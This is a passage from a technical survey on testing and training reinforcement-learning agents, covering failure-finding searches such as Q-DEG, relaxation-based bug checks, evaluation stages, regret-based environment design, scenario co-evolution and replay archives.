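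Zhao and colleagues used a separate image model, DINOv2, to measure how different the opening scenes looked. This is a fairer check of variety than counting cells in Q-DEG's own grid. Q-DEG's environments were more varied than those of both other methods for all three models. For two of the models, the failure-only search found about as many usable environments as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few arrangements. For the third, π0.5, in which failures were harder to find, Q-DEG found more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "stepping stones", unusual environments that can lead the search to others it would not reach by pursuing failure alone.

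Zhao and colleagues found that drawing settings uniformly from their full ranges was enough to produce diverse environments, but these were often so unfamiliar that the models failed every attempt. For the model π0-FAST, this method found no environment with both a success and a failure. Q-DEG does better because its environments are varied and the model can sometimes succeed in them.

Q-DEG reads the activations before the robot moves, so they describe how the model represents the scene, not what later goes wrong. Two environments could occupy distant cells and still lead to the same bad grasp. DINOv2 has the same limitation because it also uses only the opening image. The experiment therefore shows that the environments were varied, but not that the robot failed in more ways.

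### What a training history still adds

These results weaken the argument that a changing agent is needed for variety. MAP-Elites found nearly three times as many kinds of Lunar Lander failure as random testing, using one fixed policy and no record of how that policy had learned. Q-DEG produced more varied environments for three fixed models. Failures from a changing agent may be varied in other ways, but no experiment here compared failures found while an agent was changing with those found once it was fixed, using the same agent and budget.

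Saving time is a stronger reason to use the training log. MAP-Elites runs the agent on every candidate, so its 5,000 runs are practical only when each one is quick. According to Braszczyński, one simulation takes between 40 seconds and 5 minutes, so 5,000 runs would take between 56 and 417 hours one after another. Indago's surrogate learns from the log, so Indago needs only its 100 confirmation runs, which would take between one and eight hours.

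A search on a fixed policy also cannot show when a weakness appeared. Running MAP-Elites separately on two checkpoints would give two grids, but a cell that holds a failure in only one grid does not necessarily show a change in the agent's weaknesses, because the other search may have missed that failure. The same test can also fall in different cells, because the same starting force can make two versions of the agent land at different speeds.

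Q-DEG's grid is even more closely tied to one policy, because retraining alters the activations that define its axes. Zhao and colleagues retrained their models on successful attempts from environments Q-DEG had found, then ran the old and new versions on the same held-out environments. For π0.5, the success rate on Q-DEG's environments rose from 38% to 82%. For π0-FAST, it rose only from 54.8% to 56.1%, while success on the ordinary tasks fell from 96.8% to 89.6%. The nearly equal rates on Q-DEG's environments do not show whether the retrained π0-FAST failed in the same ones as before.

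## Testing at intervals during training and retraining on the bugs

Zhao and colleagues retrained their models only after the search had finished. With interval testing, the agent trains on its bugs while it is still learning. Eniser and colleagues tested the policy in six games after every 2% of training, or about 50 times per run. Nobody can inspect hundreds of results each time, so the method needs an automatic way to decide whether the policy caused a bad result.

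### Finding bugs by comparing easier and harder states

A crash alone does not show that the policy made a mistake. In a related doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, Enişer (2025) generated test states for a moon lander and a walking robot and looked for ways to avoid the crashes. At least half of the crashes were unavoidable. Random actions in the test generator had often made it impossible to save the lander before the policy took over.

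A tester would normally need a better policy to prove that a failure was avoidable. In their 2022 paper *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues avoided this need by running the same policy from two states, one easier than the other. A state s′ is easier than s, or *relaxes* it, if any solution for s also works for s′. On a highway, removing a car ahead makes the state easier. Lower ground gives a moon lander more time to land, and smoother terrain helps a walking robot. Suppose an agent gets past five cars safely but crashes when one of them is gone. The crash is a bug, because the agent could have avoided it by driving as it did with all five cars.

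The 2022 check detected only crashes, whereas Eniser and colleagues now compare rewards. Because a simulator can be partly random, they run the policy N times from each state and compare the runs in pairs. The easier state counts as a bug only if the policy earns less from it in all N comparisons. For example, if the policy earns 60, 72 and 55 in three runs from the harder state and 41, 50 and 48 from the easier one, the easier state is a bug. If the third run from the easier state had earned 58, that state would not count as a bug, even though its average reward would still be much lower.

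This strict rule prevents most false alarms. If a policy does equally well from both states and there are no ties, the easier state loses all N comparisons with probability 1/2ᴺ. In a pool of 1,000 such pairs, that produces about 31 false bugs with N = 5 and about one with N = 10. Eniser and colleagues do not give their value of N.

In a simplified highway game, Enişer could calculate the best possible policy and use it to check a version of the method that compares crash rates. That version found 632 of the 650 bugs on average, but it tried up to 500 harder variants of each state. The training loop uses a fixed list of pairs, so it will probably miss more bugs.

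The comparison also finds no bug when the policy fails from both states. A policy that crashes from almost everywhere, as at the start of training, can therefore have hardly any detectable bugs. In one ordinary training run from an earlier Lunar Lander experiment in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, the version with the fewest bugs had 17 and an average reward of 15, while the version with the highest reward, 182, had 24 bugs. Bug counts are therefore comparable only between policies with similar rewards, and Eniser and colleagues report them that way.

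Developers still have to decide what makes a state easier. For the pole-balancing task, Gross and colleagues made states easier by reducing the pole's starting angle. They found more than 100 bugs and suggested retraining on them, but did not try it. For classical planning problems, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to construct comparisons between easier and harder states automatically.

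### The training loop

Before training starts, a program called a *fuzzer* builds a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs, each with a harder and an easier state. In Enişer's version, it starts from a state, usually one already in the pool, and takes a short sequence of actions, some random and others chosen by an already well-trained policy. The fuzzer keeps the resulting state only if it is far enough from all the others, and then creates an easier state to pair with it.

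Training then repeats four steps:

1. With probability p\*, start the next episode from a recorded bug. Otherwise, use an ordinary starting state.
2. Run the episode and update the policy.
3. Recalculate p\* from the rewards of recent episodes.
4. After every 2% of training, test the current policy on all the pairs and add any bugs to the collection.

The collection keeps duplicates, so the agent practices more on persistent weaknesses. A state that was a bug in six tests appears six times, which makes it six times as likely to start an episode as a state that was a bug in one.

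Counting repeats also favours old bugs over new ones. Suppose the policy has the same bug in each of the first ten tests and then overcomes it, while another bug first appears in test 45. The old bug then has ten copies and the new one has one, so the old bug is ten times as likely to start an episode. Enişer's thesis describes a version that favours recent bugs, as the earlier Lunar Lander experiment did.

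Testing 1,000 pairs of states 50 times during training adds 100,000 simulator runs if each state is run once, and a million if each is run ten times. Eniser and colleagues do not report giving standard training extra episodes to make up for this, so their results show whether testing improves training, but not whether it is the best use of the extra simulation.

### How often to start from a bug

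If too many episodes start from bugs, the policy may get worse at the ordinary task. Eniser and colleagues therefore adjust p\* according to how steady the rewards are. They take the total rewards r₁, …, rₖ of k episodes and divide each by the largest. Δ is the average absolute change from one of these normalised rewards to the next, and

p\* = α(1 − Δ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

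If the rewards are 80, 100 and 90 and α = 0.5, dividing the rewards by 100 gives 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. The changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ = 0.15 and p\* = 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. The next episode then has a 42.5% chance of starting from a bug. If the rewards were 20, 100 and 30, the changes would be 0.8 and 0.7, so Δ would be 0.75 and p\* would fall to 0.125.

With α = 0.5, at least half of the episodes are expected to start normally, however steady the rewards are. But steady rewards do not necessarily mean the policy is good. An agent stuck at a reward of 20 has Δ = 0 and gets the maximum p\* of 0.5, the same as an agent that consistently earns 100.

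The formula also fails when rewards can be negative, as they are after a crash in Lunar Lander. Rewards of 10 and −100 become 1 and −10, so Δ is 11 and p\* is −5, which is not a probability. Enişer's version avoids this by measuring the policy's average reward from ordinary starts at intervals, smoothing those averages and rescaling them to between 0 and 1. It then uses the slope of the resulting curve instead of Δ.

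### Results in six games

Eniser and colleagues trained five agents per game with each method. They tested policies during training, grouped them by reward, and compared the number of bugs within each group, leaving out the weakest policies.

| Game | Pairs in the pool | Bugs with guided training, compared with standard training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander | 1,000 | Fewer at all reward levels | Clearly positive |
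| Highway | 1,000 | Substantially fewer across reward levels | Clearly positive |
| Go To Object | 500 | Fewer at the two highest reward levels, mixed below | Mildly positive |
| Dynamic Obstacle | 500 | Slightly fewer on average at all levels | Mildly positive |
| Intersection | 500 | Fewer for rewards of 4.5–5 and slightly fewer at the top, but more for 5–5.5 | Mixed |
| Bipedal | 1,000 | Fewer for rewards of 230–250, similar elsewhere | Mixed |

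Guided training produced high-reward policies slightly less often, but it still produced some of the best ones in every game. Each method contributes up to 250 tested policies per game, but these come from only five training runs. Successive versions of the same agent are likely to have similar bugs, so these policies are weaker evidence than the same number of independently trained ones.

Eniser and colleagues hypothesise that guided training works poorly when learning is already unstable, as it is in Bipedal. The policy may train on bugs, forget how to handle ordinary starts and then relearn them, making little overall progress. They also suggest that the policy may overfit to the bugs when a game has few of them, as Go To Object does. They lowered α to 0.35 in that game because higher values could reduce the reward from ordinary starts.

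The earlier Lunar Lander experiment compared ten guided training runs with ten normal ones. For the least buggy version from each run, guided training had fewer bugs in eight comparisons and the same number in two, averaging 10.9 bugs compared with 16.7 for normal training. Picking the least buggy version makes the counts look low for both methods. For the version with the highest reward, guided training averaged 18.4 bugs compared with 22.7, but it had more bugs than normal training in three of the ten comparisons.

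Enişer's thesis makes a stricter comparison by measuring how few bugs a guided policy can have while matching the highest reward that normal training reached. In Highway, guided training reduced bugs without lowering reward. In Lunar Lander, it helped only when the developer accepted a reward 3% lower, and in BipedalWalker it did not help. This comparison is still biased towards guided training, because Enişer discarded guided runs that never reached the required reward. The benefit in Highway is therefore the best supported, while the benefit in Lunar Lander seems to depend on how the comparison treats reward.

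### Counting bugs on the training pool

The fuzzer creates the pool of candidate states before training, and the pool stays fixed after that. The set of detected bugs changes with the policy, because an update can introduce a bug at a state or fix one. But if the policy develops a weakness that no pair in the pool exposes, repeated testing will miss it.

Eniser and colleagues report bug counts only for the pool of states that also supplies the training starts. A lower count could mean that the policy has become more reliable in general, or that it has learned to handle those states. The rewards from ordinary starts don't distinguish between these explanations, because they show only that the extra practice did little harm elsewhere.

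Testing on a second pool that the training loop never uses would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a fuzzer generates 1,000 pairs, and the developer trains on bugs from half of them. If the number of bugs falls from 40 to 20 in both halves, the improvement carries over to new states. If it falls to 20 in the training half but only to 38 in the other, most of the improvement is specific to the states the agent practised on. Without this comparison, the six results show that guided training fixes bugs from a known list, but not that it leaves fewer bugs overall.

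Generating a new pool at every pause would let the candidates change with the policy, but it could be slow. In Enişer's Lunar Lander experiments, the fuzzer took an average of 82 seconds to find each state that was different enough from the rest. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 states would take about 23 hours, and 50 pools would take almost seven weeks. Dropping the distance requirement would cut the time to seconds per pool, but the bugs found without it were less varied, with an average distance between them of 1.0 instead of 1.6.

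With a fixed pool, every version of the agent attempts the same states, so the results could show which bugs persist, disappear or return as training progresses. The runs with standard training would be the most useful for this, because those agents never practised on the bugs. But Eniser and colleagues report only the number of bugs at each test.

### Measuring performance from every starting point

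*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) describes a method that pauses training at intervals to measure how well the current policy does from different starting points, then trains more from those where it does poorly. One of its two tasks is Racetrack, in which a car has to reach a goal line on a grid without hitting a wall. The car can start in any free cell, and accelerating or braking sometimes fails because the ground is slippery. An agent can have a high average reward on this task and still fail whenever it starts in a dead end.

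The method divides the starting states into regions and chooses one state from each to test. In Racetrack, each free cell is a region. After 10,000 ordinary training episodes, the first *evaluation stage* runs the policy repeatedly from each region's chosen state until the estimate of its performance is precise enough. Training then resumes, with another evaluation stage every 10,000 episodes.

An evaluation stage can measure something other than the training reward. Engineers may care mainly about the probability of reaching the goal, but an agent rewarded only for reaching it would receive rewards too rarely to learn. The Racetrack agents therefore train with 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for a crash, while the evaluation stages can measure the probability of success.

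Each region has a score E, from 0 for the worst performance to 1 for the best. If all regions were equally likely at first, the new probability of starting in a region is proportional to 1 − E + 0.2. The 0.2 keeps the agent practising even where it already does well, which helps prevent forgetting. Three regions with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 have weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, so they receive 15%, 30% and 55% of the starts.

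A second version changes how often the agent learns from each past step, instead of changing the starting probabilities. Many learning algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly. This version trains more often on steps from episodes that started in weak regions.

With deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the evaluation stages reduced the variance in reward between starting cells by up to about 40%. They also increased the average probability of reaching the goal on two of the three tracks, but not on the third, which has a simpler layout. With a variant of the algorithm on the hardest track, the stages improved results in the difficult areas but hardly changed the overall average. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best result from several training runs, so a typical run may benefit less.

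The final Racetrack measurements cover every possible starting cell, so the improvement can't be an effect of testing on a small sample, as it might be with Eniser and colleagues' pool. In the other task, MiniGrid, the agent has to cross a grid with moving obstacles. Each evaluation stage tests only one arrangement of the obstacles per cell, but the final measurements use random arrangements. With deep Q-learning, the evaluation stages still improved the results, so the agents had learned more than how to handle the tested arrangements. With the variant algorithm, the overall gains were small, and in one comparison the average success rate fell slightly.

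### Letting the tested states follow the policy

Evaluation stages work poorly when every episode starts from the same place, because there are no other starting points to compare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) solves this by letting training restart from states the agent has already visited. The method, RARE, archives states that the agent has rarely seen and states where its prediction of future reward changes sharply from one step to the next. Before each evaluation, RARE reduces the archive to a fixed size, for example by keeping states that are far apart. The candidate starting states therefore change with the policy, although the environment stays the same.

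RARE also corrects a weakness of the earlier method. Some states are hard for any policy, so a low success rate does not always mean that the policy needs more practice. RARE therefore uses *regret*, the gap between the current policy's performance and the best possible performance. The best possible performance is unknown, so RARE substitutes the best result from a nearby state in any earlier evaluation.

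Suppose the current policy succeeds 30% of the time from a narrow alley and 60% of the time from an open area. The best success rates of earlier versions nearby were 35% and 95%. A method based only on failure rates would concentrate on the alley, where the policy fails 70% of the time. RARE concentrates on the open area, because the estimated regret is 0.35 there and 0.05 in the alley.

RARE uses earlier versions of the agent as evidence of what is possible. The estimate is less reliable where every version has failed. If no earlier evaluation covered a nearby state, RARE assumes that perfect performance is possible, so the estimated regret starts high. If the policy then fails there completely, the best recorded result is zero, which makes the estimated regret zero at the next evaluation. RARE then cannot distinguish a hard but solvable state from an impossible one. A minimum weight keeps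 such states in training, but RARE no longer prioritizes them.

On one track, agents reached the goal with a probability of 0.50 when trained with deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE. Go-Explore is the more informative comparison because it also restarts from visited states, but it prefers those visited least and does not test the policy at intervals. On another track, RARE did about as well as the other methods. In MiniGrid, deep Q-learning never found the goal, and RARE did better than Go-Explore. These averages leave out training runs that never reached the goal, so they do not show how often each method fails completely.

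Gros and colleagues tested whether regret itself helped by removing it from RARE and training agents on a track with an alley that is hard for any policy. Without regret, the agents spent too much of their training in the alley and did worse overall. Gros and colleagues had designed the track to show this effect, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain. Scherer (2025) notes that RARE had so far proved effective only in discrete environments such as these grids, whereas a robot's posture can vary continuously.

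Evaluation can also take more runs than training. Estimating a success probability near one half to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 runs. One of RARE's archives holds 151 states, so a single evaluation stage could need about 58,000 runs, nearly six times the 10,000 training episodes between stages.

As with a training log, a higher average score at a later evaluation stage may only mean that the archive now contains easier states.

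## Evolving test scenarios together with the agent

Eniser and colleagues test every version of the agent on the same pool of states. In *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain*, Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019) change the tests as the agent trains. An evolutionary algorithm searches for environment configurations, which they call *scenarios*, that the current policy handles badly. The agent trains on these scenarios, and the algorithm then searches again. They call this method *scenario co-evolution*.

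### A factory with four movable obstacles

The agent controls a robot on a 7-by-8 grid with five fixed workstations. The robot has to carry five items between workstations, following a set order for each item. It earns 100 points for a correct pick-up or drop-off and loses 50 for an incorrect one. It also loses 1 point for each move and 100 for bumping into an obstacle or the edge of the grid. The robot succeeds if it gets every item fully processed.

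Only four obstacles change position between episodes, so a scenario is a list of four grid cells. There are at most 367,290 scenarios, the number of ways to choose four of the 56 cells. Gabor and colleagues exclude unsolvable scenarios, such as those that wall off a workstation.

A scenario's score is the agent's *return*, the total reward it earns in the episode, and the algorithm looks for low scores. It starts with 500 random scenarios and evolves them for 500 generations against the current policy:

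1. To choose a parent, draw 250 scenarios from the population and take the hardest.
2. Combine two parents by taking each obstacle's position from one or the other.
3. Occasionally move an obstacle by one cell, or add a completely random scenario.
4. Pool the old and new scenarios and keep the 500 hardest.

The agent then trains for one episode on each of the 500 scenarios, and evolution resumes against the updated policy. Over 10,000 training episodes, this cycle happens about 20 times.

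More than 90% of the time, Step 1 picks one of the five hardest scenarios in the population as the parent. Gabor and colleagues add random scenarios to counteract this bias.

The agent learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus 0.95 times the estimate for the best next action. If the reward for a move is −1 and the best next action is estimated at 100, the estimate moves towards −1 + 0.95 × 100 = 94. The network's input includes a map of the obstacles, so the agent can learn different routes for different scenarios.

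### Training on evolved scenarios

The first experiment compared this agent with one that trained on random scenarios. Gabor and colleagues tested both on 1,000 random scenarios after every 250 training episodes. After the same number of training episodes, the co-evolved agent earned clearly higher scores and solved more of the scenarios. If anything, the test favoured the other agent, which had trained on scenarios drawn in the same way.

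Evolution takes computing time, however. When both methods had about 50,000 seconds (14 hours), the co-evolved agent was only slightly ahead. Each method was run only once in that comparison, so the difference could be luck.

Evolution also had to run long enough between training rounds for co-evolution to outperform random scenarios. With 5 or 10 generations per round, the results were about the same, because the population barely changed and the agent kept training on similar layouts. Co-evolution already had an advantage with 25 or 50 generations.

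Gabor and colleagues attribute the improvement to an "exam effect", in which an agent that can solve hard scenarios can also solve easy ones, so it does not need to practise them. This assumes that learning a hard scenario does not make the agent forget an easier one.

### Testing another agent with the evolved scenarios

In the second experiment, Gabor and colleagues took an agent that had trained only on random scenarios and tested it on 100 random scenarios and on the 100 hardest scenarios from a co-evolution run. The agent got many more negative scores on the evolved scenarios, some extremely low, and every negative score meant a failed episode. Scenarios that evolved against one agent were therefore also hard for another.

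Gabor and colleagues suggest that such scenarios can test any agent, however it was trained, but they tried them on only one other kind. Both agents used the same network design and learning algorithm, so they may share weaknesses. Random scenarios are also a weak baseline. A search aimed directly at the second agent might have found harder tests in the same time.

The experiment did not measure how varied the scenarios were. The 100 hardest may have three obstacles in the same narrow passage and differ only in the fourth, in which case they would all expose the same weakness. Gabor and colleagues list diversity as an open problem and describe several kinds of hard scenario: obstacles can hem in the robot, obstruct a workstation, or sit where most routes cross. They suggest that changes in the agent may already encourage some variety. Biagiola and Tonella suggested something similar about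 training failures, but neither study tested the idea.

### Why failure alone rewards impossible scenarios

Gabor and colleagues needed their filter because a walled-off workstation lowers every policy's score, so a search for low scores would favour such scenarios.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, ran this kind of search without a filter. They trained a program to build mazes and rewarded it when the agent's reward was low, which gave it an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. Agents trained on these mazes learned to solve paths no longer than agents trained on random mazes could. In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The adversary's strength was gradually raised from a tenth of the robot's own to equal it. At full strength, the adversary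 could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

The alternative is to score a scenario by *regret*, the best achievable return minus the agent's return, as RARE does for starting states. Dennis and colleagues illustrate regret with two environments. Success earns 100 points in the first and is impossible in the second, where the best achievable return is 0. The table compares a policy that never attempts the task with one that always does.

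| | Solvable environment | Impossible environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best achievable return | 100 | 0 |
| Return of the policy that never tries | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of the policy that never tries | 100 | 0 |
| Return of the policy that always tries | 100 | −1 |
| Regret of the policy that always tries | 0 | 1 |

The policy that never tries earns 0 both in the environment where it could have earned 100 and in the one where no policy can earn more than 0, so its returns can't be used to choose which to test. Its regret can, because it is 100 in the first environment and 0 in the second.

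The choice of score also affects which policy looks better. The policy that never tries has a better worst-case return than the policy that always tries (0 versus −1), but its worst-case regret is higher (100 versus 1).

Regret on an impossible scenario can be above zero, because some failures earn more than others. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case regret still leads to a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between the rewards for success and failure is large enough. Suppose successes earn 90 to 100 points and failures earn 0 to 10. Failing a solvable scenario then gives a regret of at least 80, while regret on an impossible one cannot exceed 10. The factory's rewards may not meet the second condition, because a robot that fails after processing four of the five items can earn hundreds of points more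 than one that fails by repeatedly bumping into a wall.

### Estimating regret

Finding the best achievable return is usually as hard as solving the scenario, so practical methods estimate it. Most of this work belongs to *unsupervised environment design*, in which a developer specifies what can vary in an environment and an algorithm chooses the settings to train on as the agent improves.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret with a second agent. Both agents attempt each new maze several times, and the estimate is the second agent's best return minus the main agent's average. If the second agent earns 0, 80 and 70 and the main agent earns 0, 30 and 0, the estimate is 80 − 10 = 70. The maze builder and the second agent learn to raise this number, and the main agent learns to lower it.

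PAIRED's main agents then attempted mazes that people had designed. In one, the labyrinth, they reached the goal in 40% of 50 trials. The success rate was 10% for agents whose maze builder was rewarded only for low returns and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED's main agents succeeded in 18% of trials, and the others never did.

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how capable its second agent is. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is for an impossible maze. A tester who relied on this estimate would overlook weaknesses that the two agents share.

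Many later methods store high-scoring scenarios and replay them, and they estimate regret from the main agent's own experience. *TRACED* (2025) describes the two usual estimates:

- *Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest return the agent has ever earned on a scenario and subtracts the return it currently predicts.
- *Positive value loss* measures how far the agent exceeds its own predictions and ignores the times when it falls short of them.

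In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain why Maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss can both miss hard scenarios. Maximum Monte Carlo gives a high score only after the agent has made at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest scenarios. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than predicted, but on hard scenarios the agent tends to do worse.

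In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation scenarios, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Neither reliably identified the scenarios the agent solved only some of the time. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, and positive value loss was so noisy that it often gave high scores to scenarios the agent had already mastered. Methods that use these estimates therefore spend much of their training on scenarios that teach the agent little. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts poorly because its sensors cover only part of its surroundings.

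In one experiment, agents trained well with a nearly exact measure of regret, their failure rate on scenarios known to be solvable. With unsolvable scenarios included, the same score worked badly, because an impossible scenario has a failure rate of 100%. The comparison is good evidence that regret is useful when the estimate is accurate, and that accuracy depends on knowing which scenarios are solvable.

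### Scores that avoid the best achievable return

Rutherford and colleagues propose replacing regret with *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a scenario. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and is zero if it always succeeds or always fails. Their method runs the current policy on thousands of random scenarios, keeps the most learnable ones, and mixes them with new random scenarios for training. To compare agents, they ran each one on 10,000 random solvable scenarios, then reran it on those where it did worst, because some of the first failures were bad luck. Agents trained with learnability did better on their worst scenarios than agents trained with the usual regret estimates.

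A score that is good for choosing training scenarios can be poor for choosing test scenarios. Learnability, the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate, is low for two kinds of scenarios that a tester would want to know about. It is about 0.01 (0.99 × 0.01) for a scenario that the agent fails once in 100 attempts, and zero for a solvable scenario that the agent always fails.

Researchers still disagree about which score is best for training. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability. Mead and colleagues found that learnability performed poorly in mazes where the agent may need a key to unlock a door. Random generation rarely produces a maze in which the door blocks every route, so agents get little practice with the key.

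Mead and colleagues' own estimate compares the agent's highest predicted return during an episode with what follows. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 40 at the start, 70 near the door, and 10 after a wrong turn. It seems to have missed an opportunity worth about 70 − 10 = 60. The full score averages such differences over the episode. In the key mazes, replay worked much better with this estimate than with either of the usual ones. But the agent may wrongly predict success in an impossible maze, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any scenario it has never solved, including hard ones that are solvable.

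*Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2025) scores a scenario by how much training on it improves the policy's return. The method runs the policy on the scenario before and after the update and takes the difference, so a rise from 20 to 35 gives a score of 15. An impossible scenario scores zero because training on it brings no improvement. Li and colleagues argue that regret gives only an upper limit on what an agent can learn. In their lunar-landing experiments, scenarios with higher regret tended to produce larger improvements, but with a lot of variation. *PACE* (2026) avoids the extra simulator runs by measuring how much a scenario changes the policy's parameters. A large change shows that the policy reacted to the scenario, but not necessarily that the scenario exposed a fault.

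Regret can also guide tests of a finished agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in a football video game where a fixed policy, TiZero, does worse than a reference policy. If the reference policy does better from the same position, TiZero probably missed an opportunity. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and, for each reference policy, keeps the highest-regret situation in every cell. Like PAIRED, it misses weaknesses that both policies share.

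### Cycling and forgetting

A search that follows only the latest policy can end up repeating itself, even with a perfect score. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours rock, the other learns to play paper, so the first learns to play scissors, and so on. Both players keep adapting, but neither gets better at the game overall.

The same could happen in the factory. Suppose the evolved scenarios block the left aisle until the robot learns to use the right one. They then block the right aisle, and the robot forgets how to use it while relearning the left one. By then, evolution has dropped the scenarios that block the left aisle, because they no longer scored as hard once the robot had learned to solve them. The search has to rediscover these scenarios now that they are relevant again. The co-evolved agent did well on random scenarios, which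 suggests that forgetting was not severe in Gabor and colleagues' experiment, but they did not retest the agent on old scenarios.

*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) distinguishes cycling from *coevolutionary forgetting*, in which one side loses the ability to beat an opponent it could once beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives a measured example, in which an adversary trained against successive versions of the Go program KataGo, from an older one to the latest. For much of its training, the adversary beat both of these versions in more than 90% of games. At its strongest, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest version playing without search, but as training continued, its win rate against the older version fell to about 22%. The adversary had specialised in the latest version's weaknesses. If KataGo's developers had then returned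 to the older version, this adversary would have tested it poorly.

Researchers disagree about how harmful cycling is. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) warns that improvements may come and go without accumulating, although competition can also maintain diversity. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes attackers and defenders that keep adapting to each other, and argues that cycling prevents forgetting because the attackers may return to an old strategy at any time. In its experiments, the defenders' survival time rose and fell repeatedly, and progress stalled when either side stopped adapting. But survival times would also rise and fall if the defenders forgot each old strategy and had to relearn it. Testing the latest defenders against stored copies of earlier attackers would show whether the defenders had retained their skills.

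### Archives of old scenarios

The usual remedy is an archive, which in competitive games often holds earlier versions of the opponent. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019) adds a copy of the opponent to a pool after each round of the opponent's training and samples uniformly from the pool, so the agent keeps facing opponents it has already beaten. An archive is not always necessary. The Go program AlphaGo used a similar pool, but *AI and Wargaming* notes that its successor AlphaZero reached master level by playing only against its current policy.

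An archive of test scenarios can store the configurations themselves. Li and colleagues report that PAIRED agents forget past environments as they train on new ones, and that later methods replay stored scenarios to prevent this. Prioritised Level Replay, one of these methods, chooses scenarios partly by their score and partly by how long ago the agent last trained on them. The time since last training matters because a stored score reflects the agent's policy when the score was recorded. If an agent mastered a scenario 5,000 episodes ago and has since forgotten it, the score stays low until the agent tries the scenario again.

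However, training archives have limited space and usually discard the scenarios that a tester would need to detect forgetting. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) scores newly generated scenarios at every training iteration and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. If a full archive holds scenarios with estimated regrets of 80, 60, 50 and 5, a new scenario with an estimated regret of 30 would replace the one with 5. If the agent later forgets how to solve the discarded scenario, testing it on the archive will not show this.

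Storing every scenario takes little space, but retesting the agent on all of them takes many simulator runs. In Gabor and colleagues' set-up, saving all 500 scenarios from each of 20 rounds would give an archive of up to 10,000. Rerunning the whole archive after every round would take up to 105,000 episodes, about ten times as many as the training itself. Rerunning a random sample of 500 after each round would take 10,000 episodes. If the agent had started to fail again on 2% of the scenarios in a large archive, a sample of that size would include about ten of them.

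An archive can also fill up with near-copies. Li and colleagues found that scenarios from their trained generator were less varied than randomly generated ones. The team then added a new scenario to the archive only if the agent visited sufficiently different states in it than in the stored scenarios. This raised variety to about the level of random generation. As with Q-DEG, more varied environments do not necessarily make the agent fail in more ways.

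*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) archives both policies and environments. A language model writes both as Python programs for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. After each round, the method runs every stored policy in every stored environment and finds the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate.

For example, suppose an old policy succeeds in 90% of episodes in an old maze and 20% in a new one, while a new policy succeeds in 30% and 80%. If the agent uses the old policy in five of every 12 episodes and the new policy in the other seven, it succeeds 55% of the time in both mazes, whereas the new policy alone would succeed only 30% of the time in the old maze. The next environment then has to be hard for the mixture, not just for the latest policy.

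Sygkounas and colleagues found that keeping only the latest policy led to forgetting, and the mixture was essential to prevent it. The mixture preserves old skills by keeping the old programs rather than teaching one policy to solve both mazes. Their score is also the success rate alone, so they need handwritten checks to reject impossible mazes, as Gabor and colleagues did in the factory.

Testers can also use the full grid of results to see which old environments each later policy fails. But these policies are programs that a language model rewrites between rounds, so they may forget differently from successive checkpoints of a neural network. The grid also grows quickly, and filling it for ten policies and ten environments, with 100 episodes for each pair, takes 10,000 runs.

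## Building environments from the current policy's weaknesses

Gabor and colleagues' search finds scenarios with low scores but does not identify what those scenarios have in common. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) first look for a property that predicts an agent's failures, then build environments with that property. Their method, WEDGE, trains agents that search simulated homes for an object such as a bowl or a laptop.

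### From failed searches to a measurable weakness

WEDGE begins by running the current policy on a set of ordinary episodes and recording which ones it fails. It then works as follows:

1. Draw 15 successful and 15 failed episodes. Describe each with measurements such as the size of the house, the length of the shortest route to the target, and how far along that route the target first comes into view.
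2. Give these descriptions to a language model, which proposes five features that might predict failure and writes each as a short Python function.
3. Compute each feature for all the recorded episodes and reject those that don't predict failure.
4. Choose the feature with the largest effect on the success rate.
5. Build new episodes by moving the target object, changing the starting point or generating a new house. Keep those in which the feature takes a value that gives the policy trouble.
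6. Run the policy five times in each remaining episode, and keep the episodes it solves two or three times.
7. Train the agent on these episodes, then diagnose it again.

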